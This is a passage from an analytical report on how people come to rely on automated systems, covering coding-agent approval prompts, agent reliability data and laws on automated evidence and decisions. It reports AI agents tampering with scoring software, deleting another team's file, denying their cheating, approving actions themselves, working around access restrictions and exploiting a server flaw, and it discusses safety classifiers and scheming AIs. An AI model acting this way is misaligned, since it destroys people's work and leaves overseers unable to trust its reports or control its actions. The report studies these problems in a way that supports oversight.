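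In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Manzey and colleagues had looked for this kind of decline among engineering students and found none.

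The testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects, who might be more careful. Anthropic also does not say whether it chose the moment of the switch at random. If it did not, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start. Some of the drop would then reflect differences between people rather than growing fatigue.

The same problem affects the February study, because the people who reach 750 sessions are unusual. Anyone who signed up after 19 September and reached that total before Anthropic published its results on 18 February averaged about five sessions a day. Programmers who dislike leaving an agent unattended may well use it less. Suppose 100 people start using the agent, of whom 20 always turn the prompts off and 80 never do. If ten from the first group and 15 from the second reach 750 sessions, the share with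 the prompts off rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their behaviour. Anthropic mentions another possibility, that new users start with prompts on by default and take time to set the product up as they prefer.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to follow the same people over time, including those who quit, and measure how carefully they review what they approve. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long each approval takes and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. It also describes planting harmless but wrong proposals to see whether reviewers catch them. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

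| Evidence | Earned trust | Fatigue with prompts | Different mix of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person's use of automatic approval | Rises after verified successes | Rises after many prompts, whatever the results | Stays about the same |
| Planted wrong commands | People still catch the serious ones | People catch fewer as prompts accumulate | Each person catches about as many as before |
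| After the agent makes a serious mistake | People turn prompts back on | Little change | Little change among those who stay |

A company could also randomly give some new users fewer approval prompts for routine commands. If fatigue is the main cause, those users should be slower to turn the prompts off.

The experiment with paid testers makes fatigue hard to dismiss as a cause of the rise from 20% to 40%, but it cannot show how much fatigue contributed. The internal data make it plausible that earned trust also played some part, and the February study cannot rule out a large effect from the changing mix of users.

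### Replacing the human reviewer

A tired programmer catches fewer dangerous commands, so fatigue can make it reasonable to turn approval prompts off. Suppose reading a prompt takes ten cents' worth of attention and a dangerous command would do $5,000 of damage. Reading prompts is then worthwhile for a programmer who catches 80% of dangerous commands if more than one command in 40,000 is dangerous, but for a programmer who catches 5%, only if more than one in 2,500 is. A programmer whose catch rate is in between might do better to review fewer commands more carefully.

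Anthropic responded by having another AI system do most of the reviewing. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans defaulted to "auto mode", in which a classifier blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or beyond what the user asked for. In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

Keeping the human reviewer alongside the classifier would have added little. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. Commands that were hard for the classifier seem to have been hard for people too.

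The classifier did worse in an earlier test on real mistakes. Anthropic had collected 52 cases from its staff's work in which Claude attempted a dangerous action without the user's authorisation, and the classifier let 17% through. In these misses, it usually identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. It might, for example, treat a request to "clean up" a set of changes as permission to overwrite a project's shared history. Anthropic said auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

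The new default also means that a later rise in automatic approval will be weaker evidence of growing trust, because a programmer who never changes the settings will now defer more than an equally trusting programmer did a year earlier. Some actions had already gone ahead without human review and without users knowing. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that Claude sometimes approved actions itself, such as creating an email draft, even when the user had selected "Needs approval".

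Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings, since an agent that waits for permission gets less done. It reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, although teams that were already more productive may have been quicker to adopt it. In February, it described experienced users as active monitors and warned against rules requiring people to approve every action. In August, it said many users click through prompts without thinking. Both descriptions could be accurate, since someone can ignore prompts and still watch the results, but both support showing people fewer prompts. Outside researchers could test the findings by repeating the experiment with programmers working on their own projects.

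### How reliable the agents were in late 2026

Greater reliance is easier to justify if the agents rarely cheat or exceed their instructions. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of 25 scenarios, in which agents attempt each version five times. Cheating includes tampering with the software that scores the work and crossing a boundary to finish a task. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with others from the same test reported by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

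| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gray Swan wrote its scenarios to detect cheating, so the results are better for comparing models than for predicting how often a model will cheat in ordinary work. If these rates did hold in everyday use, a programmer who ran 750 sessions with one task each would see about six cases of cheating with GPT-6.2 Astra and about 470 with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

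Programmers can't rely on the agent to tell them when it has cheated. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that all five leading models it tested had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. A programmer who checks only that the code passes its tests will count a cheat that passes as another success.

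Agents have also caused problems outside test environments. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Claude also worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says these cases had minimal impact. They still matter for programmers who leave an agent unattended, because a restriction protects less if the agent tries to get around it.

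*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collected 3,607 public reports of similar problems with agents. About 43% involved an agent doing more than the user wanted, and 17% involved destructive actions. An AI classifier rated 79% of the incidents as negligible or minor and 3% as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and they can't be used to calculate an error rate because the number of tasks that went well is unknown.

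These sources show that whether programmers are right to approve more actions automatically depends heavily on which model they use. None of the sources measures errors among the users in Anthropic's February study, so they can't show whether those users were right to do so.

### A new model behind a familiar product

A coding agent keeps its name and a programmer's permission settings when the model inside it changes. Opus 4.6 was among the models available for Claude Code when Anthropic published its study in February 2026, and by December Anthropic had released Opus 5.5. In June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule that let some commands run without an approval prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Someone who wrote such a rule after months of good results with one model automatically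 extended that trust to the next.

A new model may deserve more or less trust than the old one. Further training can remove bad habits or introduce new ones, and a more capable model may find ways around a restriction that would have stopped its predecessor. People also give better models harder tasks, for which the old record is little help in predicting performance. The developer's name is a poor guide to behaviour too. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as its Gemini 4 Neon, although Gray Swan's reports on the two models appeared within a week of each other.

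An agent's good record may not carry over when the same model works in a new setting. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with more than 20,000 agents and found that agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so. Of those that saw a cheat accepted, 94% cheated too, and 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A programmer who has tested one agent thoroughly therefore has little evidence about how a team of its copies will behave.

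### Pressure to defer when nobody can check

Programmers can run code to see whether it works, and can often undo a bad change. Anthropic notes that trust may develop more slowly in fields such as law, medicine and finance, where checking an agent's work takes more effort. But Ryan Greenblatt argues in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in February 2026, that as AI improves, avoiding deference will become "increasingly uncompetitive and infeasible" for more and more decisions.

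Much of the pressure to let agents act without approval comes from their speed. Greenblatt suggests that AIs as capable as top human experts might work more than 30 times as fast as people. Suppose an AI can complete a research step in one day, and a person needs ten days to check it. A laboratory that checks every step before starting the next will complete one every 11 days, while a rival that checks nothing will complete one every day. More reviewers would help only if they could divide up the checking or if the steps were independent.

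Greenblatt considers a much larger handover than letting agents run commands without approval, in which laboratories would let AIs do almost all the work of developing safer successors, managing outside threats and making strategic decisions. For this to go well, the AIs must not be secretly working against people, and they must do good work even when nobody can tell good work from bad. A track record can't directly establish this, because people can't count successes they can't verify. They would have to test the AIs on tasks they can check and judge whether the same behaviour would carry over to tasks they can't.

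Greenblatt hopes that people would not have to get everything right at the start. If the first AIs they trusted were good enough, each generation could improve the judgement and reliability of the next, making it safer to defer to. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this is possible but unsure how easy it would be. Greenblatt also warns that deferring in a hurry would carry huge risks, and would much prefer to have more time.

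One reply is that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an AI agent, however capable it is, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues. A developer could build a very capable agent that still has to consult a person before certain actions. But Greenblatt's argument is about what happens to that developer when its rivals remove the requirement. The reply is much stronger if customers or governments demand the same restraint from every developer.

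Competition can also give companies a reason to keep people in charge of the most important decisions, since a company whose agent deletes a customer's data may lose that customer. The software developer Simon Willison reports that Claude Code's team still reviews critical changes by hand, though it increasingly uses automated review for less central parts of the product. This incentive works only when someone notices the error and the error hurts the company. It is therefore weakest for the tasks that most concern Greenblatt, where mistakes may stay hidden for years or mostly harm other people.

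A more basic objection is that competition can lead people to defer to an AI without giving them any reason to believe it. In Sobel's model, an adviser whose aims conflict with those of the person it advises behaves well until enough is at stake, so an AI's good results on tasks people can check might be little evidence of how it will behave on tasks they can't. Greenblatt mostly sets this possibility aside by assuming that people have dealt separately with AIs that scheme against them. Without that assumption, a laboratory that stops checking an AI's work so it can keep up with rivals could be handing its most important decisions to an AI whose aims it has never been able to test.

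Greenblatt also considers partial deference, in which people keep the decisions that AIs still handle badly, such as strategy, and delegate the rest. This would limit the damage from misplaced trust while it lasted, but Greenblatt expects it to end soon because human work will become too slow.

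## Laws that govern reliance on automated systems

A developer can more easily keep people in charge of its AI if the law holds its rivals to the same standard. But the law can also make people's deference to computers harder to undo. For about 25 years, for example, criminal courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not.

### The presumption that a computer was working

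Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require anyone relying on computer evidence to show that nobody had misused the computer, that it had been operating properly, and that any faults had not affected its output. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a House of Lords transcript, records that Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews English law. Since then, the common-law presumption that computers operate properly has applied. According to Computer Weekly, the Post Office supported the repeal.

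The presumption that a computer was working properly saves effort when faults are rare and easy to demonstrate. A court hearing a shoplifting case shouldn't need an engineer to explain the shop's till. The presumption is much harsher on defendants who cannot inspect the computer, such as the subpostmasters who ran Post Office branches.

Horizon, which the Post Office introduced in the late 1990s, recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash the branch should hold. It was ordinary accounting software, not AI, and followed rules that programmers had written rather than learning from data. Its faults could make a branch's cash look short. If it counted a £5,000 payment to the branch twice, for example, the branch would appear to be £5,000 short.

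The Post Office brought its own prosecutions and could present such a figure in court as reliable. The subpostmaster then needed evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, controlled the system and its records. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, argued in the Lords that the presumption had in effect reversed the burden of proof in some cases.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters on evidence from Horizon between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 convictions in the previous 11 years. The rate rose from about 8 a year to about 55. Either Horizon was detecting thefts that earlier accounts had missed, or it was reporting shortfalls that did not exist. The convictions could not show which, because the courts had presumed that Horizon worked.

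Suppose, with invented numbers, that courts convict 90% of subpostmasters who stole and 80% of those the software wrongly accuses, because innocent people cannot find the software's fault. A conviction is only 1.125 times as likely if the software was right as if it was wrong, so it is almost no evidence about the software. But someone who assumes that courts test the software independently, and convict only 5% of the wrongly accused, will think a conviction is 18 times as likely if the software was right. That person would see a few dozen convictions as overwhelming proof that the software is reliable.

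The Post Office treated a jury's 2010 conviction of the subpostmaster Seema Misra as a vindication of Horizon. After the verdict, a Post Office lawyer told colleagues in an email that a public inquiry later published that the prosecution had defeated every criticism of the system. The lawyer hoped the verdict would discourage other defendants from blaming Horizon.

Both the presumption and the Post Office's conduct contributed to the wrongful convictions. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of them in 2021, it found that the Post Office had failed to investigate problems with Horizon or disclose them to defendants. Section 69 might not have prevented the convictions, since a prosecutor could often satisfy it with a certificate from someone responsible for the computer. But it would at least have required a named person to vouch for Horizon, and the defence could then have challenged that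 person. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in May 2024.

Reform of the presumption has been slow. The UK government sought views on it from January to April in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). In February 2026 Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69, then withdrew the amendment and proposed a revised version in March. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the Lords that the justice minister seemed determined to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases, instead of a new statute. Chakrabarti withdrew the revised amendment too, trusting the minister to follow up with new rules and guidance for prosecutors, according to Westminster Brief. But the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules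 2026* (2026), most of which took effect that October, left the parts on expert and hearsay evidence unchanged.

Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* (2026) quotes the official objection to reform from 2024, that changing the burden of proof could impede prosecutors. Arbuthnot replied that criminal courts had not "ground to a halt" in the countries the government itself had used for comparison. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict procedure for authenticating evidence.

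As a compromise, courts could match their scrutiny to the type of system. Probable Futures, a research project on AI in law enforcement, proposes three tiers, with the strictest for complex probabilistic systems. Courts would then not have to examine every till, but Horizon might have escaped the strictest tier because it was a conventional program. American federal courts have not settled the question either. A proposed Rule 707 would hold some machine-generated evidence to the standards for expert witnesses, but the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (May 2026) recommended no action on it yet.

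### When a credit score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company might try to avoid this rule by having an employee sign each decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (case C-634/21, 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the scores that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates to predict whether people will repay. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, named in the judgment only as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held about her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued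 that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. The Court of Justice reasoned that the word "decision" was broad enough to cover the calculation of a score, that SCHUFA's calculation was automated, and that its effect was significant because the lender "draws strongly" on the result. It concluded that calculating a score is itself an automated decision where the score plays "a determining role" in granting credit.

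In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank had formal authority over the loan, but the court asked what had real authority. It also had a practical reason to ask, because if only the bank counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score under the rules on automated decisions. The bank could not explain it either, since it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

Under this test, calculating a new score may not count as a decision if lenders treat it as one factor among many. If they come to trust it and refuse almost everyone with a low score, calculating it does count as a decision, even if the agency has not changed the formula. The score is then lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The person also gains safeguards, including the rights to ask for human intervention and to contest the outcome.

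The court did not say how much reliance is too much, and it took the finding about refusals from the German court without measuring reliance itself. A bank that refuses 196 of 200 applicants with low scores would seem to meet the test. But if its officers would have refused 150 of those 196 without seeing the score, the score added only 46 refusals. Like the follow rate, the legal test therefore does not separate influence from agreement. A bank could also try to escape the test by telling officers to approve some low-scoring applicants, whether or not those approvals were sensible.

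The Court of Justice strengthened the right to an explanation in February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

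The referring court seriously doubted that existing German law could authorise SCHUFA's scoring, because the law regulated the use of scores but not their calculation. In February 2024 the German government proposed a provision that would have regulated both calculation and use, and barred scores based on home addresses or social media data. Parliament had not passed it when its term ended in early 2025.

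### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, including most of those that assess people's creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Another article requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

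Article 14 names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system. This is probably the weakest of the requirements, because awareness does not reliably prevent over-reliance. For example, the doctors in Pakistan who did worse with faulty advice from ChatGPT had just completed training on how to evaluate AI critically.

For some systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 also requires at least two people to confirm each match separately. The second check adds less protection than it seems to if both people mistake a close resemblance for a match.

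None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the act, which include credit scoring. The rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. Annex III systems originally had to comply by August 2026, but the EU postponed the date through an amending law, published in July according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

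The delay happened partly because the technical standards were late. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Developers who follow these standards can presume that they comply with the corresponding parts of the act, so without them companies are less certain what counts as effective oversight.

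### Whether reviewers can do what the law asks

Green surveyed 41 oversight policies and found little evidence that people can do what the policies require. Green also argues that such policies can make matters worse. A rule that a person must review each decision reassures the public and makes it easier for a government to adopt a flawed system. When the system causes harm, the agency can blame the reviewer, who had little control over it, instead of the officials who bought it and the company that built it.

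Human review can leave people worse off even when reviewers catch some errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency rejects any system if more than 2% of its final decisions are wrong. A vendor offers one that is wrong 6% of the time. The agency buys it, assuming that reviewers will catch 80% of the errors and leave 1.2% of decisions wrong. If they catch only 20%, 4.8% of decisions will be wrong. Without the promise of human review, the agency would have rejected the system.

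Green would therefore require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a particular kind of decision, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before adopting the algorithm. The public could examine the justification before the agency went ahead.

The main reply is that human review catches some errors. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County noticed many families whose risk scores were too low, and the intensive-care doctors in the simulated ward stopped most of the dangerous doses. In the example, dismissing the reviewers after buying the system would raise the error rate from 4.8% to 6%.

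The reply is right about reviewers who have their own source of information and time to use it. The Allegheny staff could read the family's records, and the doctors had chosen a dose before seeing the AI's. But a law that only requires a human reviewer does not guarantee these conditions. Reviewers can also add errors, as most of the bail judges did when they overruled an algorithm. The evidence therefore supports keeping reviewers where a test shows that they help, which is close to what Green proposes. Before adopting a system, an agency could give reviewers cases with known answers, including some where the system's recommendation is wrong, and compare their decisions with the system's.

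The SCHUFA judgment addresses part of Green's criticism, since having an employee who nearly always follows the score no longer exempts it from Article 22. But one of Article 22's safeguards is a right to human intervention, which may bring in another reviewer with the same limitations.

### Testing the system instead of the reviewer

The law can also require the organisation to test the system itself, as FHFA's validation process does for mortgage credit scores. Since 2011, American banks have had similar general guidance on model risk, the potential for losses from decisions based on a model's output. On 17 April 2026, the three main federal bank regulators replaced that guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

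The new guidance keeps the central idea of "effective challenge", which means that experts should examine a model critically. They should be independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. A bank should generally validate a model before first using it, compare its predictions with what later happens, and monitor it as customers and markets change. The same principles apply to models from outside vendors, even if the vendor keeps the code secret. If a bank extends a model to a new purpose, it should consider further analysis. For example, if a bank's payslip software counted as a model and the bank moved it from personal loans to mortgages, the bank would have to ask whether the old record still applied.

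However, the guidance gives banks a lot of freedom. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law. The 2011 version called for banks to review each model at least once a year, but the new one lets the timing depend on the model. The regulators also withdrew a 1997 document on how to examine credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

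The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, although it says banks should still work out suitable controls for them. KPMG (2026) reports that the regulators planned to ask for information about these systems. The guidance also excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so it would not have covered a program like Horizon.

Most evidence for validation comes from cases where testing exposed a problem, not from comparisons between banks with and without such guidance. In Michigan's independent test, the sepsis alarm was much less accurate than its maker had reported. Repeating the work also helps, though a diligent bank can still be badly wrong. Rajan and colleagues' mortgage default model improved when they refitted it each year, but its errors on 2006 loans remained very large.

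How often to validate depends on what a failure would cost. Suppose a full validation costs *R*, a sound model goes bad with probability *λ* in any year, and a bad model costs the bank *L* a year until a validation reveals the problem. If the bank validates every *T* years, a failure goes unnoticed for an average of *T*/2 years. The average yearly cost is then roughly

*R*/*T* + *λLT*/2,

which is lowest when *T* = √(2*R*/(*λL*)). With a validation cost of $100,000 and a 10% yearly chance of failure, a bank should validate a model every year if a failure would cost $2 million a year, but only every four years if it would cost $125,000.

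This supports the regulators' decision not to set one interval for every model. But it also shows how a good record can lead a bank to check too rarely. If a bank concludes from several years without a failure that the yearly chance of failure is 2.5% when it is really 10%, it will wait twice as long between validations as it should.

### Approvals that expire

A bank can postpone a validation, but it cannot ignore an expired approval. Replacing open-ended approvals with ones that expire shifts the burden of making the case from those who want to withdraw a system to those who want to keep it. This removes part of the advantage a system has from already being in use.

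The AI Act makes limited use of expiry dates. When an outside body certifies a high-risk system, the certificate lasts at most four years for Annex III systems and five years for AI in regulated products, and renewal requires a new assessment. But developers of credit scoring systems assess their own compliance, so they have no such certificate to renew.

The evidence for expiring approvals is indirect. Many healthcare organisations kept the original version of Epic's sepsis model for years after a better one came out. A fixed end date would have forced each of them to decide whether to keep it. No study has compared similar organisations with expiring and open-ended approvals, so nobody knows how often an end date would have led organisations to switch, or whether renewal would have become a formality.

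Expiry also works poorly when nothing is ready to replace the system, because an end date puts pressure on an incumbent only if a rival is available or people can do the work without the system for a while. If FHFA's approval of Classic FICO had run out in 2022, lenders would have had no other score that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's software could accept. FHFA would almost certainly have renewed the approval, and everyone in the market would have expected that.

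### Cases decided without the system

An organisation could test whether people can still do the work by having them decide a random share of cases without the system. A bank, for example, might hide the credit score from its officers for one application in 20. The results would show what the score adds, and the officers would keep some practice at reading files. They would probably also approve some applicants the score would have rejected, so the bank would learn how a few of those people repay.

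This approach has the most direct evidence as a way to measure a system's influence. The Dane County trial used it and found that the bail assessment barely changed judges' decisions. The trial also showed that a working court can run such a comparison. The evidence that occasional unaided cases preserve skill is much weaker, because the colonoscopy studies did not test regular practice without AI.

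People whose cases are decided without the system may get worse decisions. Withholding the system is easier to justify when nobody knows whether it helps, as in Dane County, than when good trials have shown that it does. A hospital with strong evidence for its mammography AI could instead have radiologists record an opinion before seeing the AI's result, though they might look less carefully if they knew the result was coming.

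A bank that uses small samples also has to wait a long time for a clear answer. If it makes 500 loans a year without the score and 3% of the borrowers default, chance alone could move that rate by about 1.5 percentage points in either direction. After five years and 2,500 loans, the margin would fall to about 0.7 points, but by then the vendor might have replaced the score.
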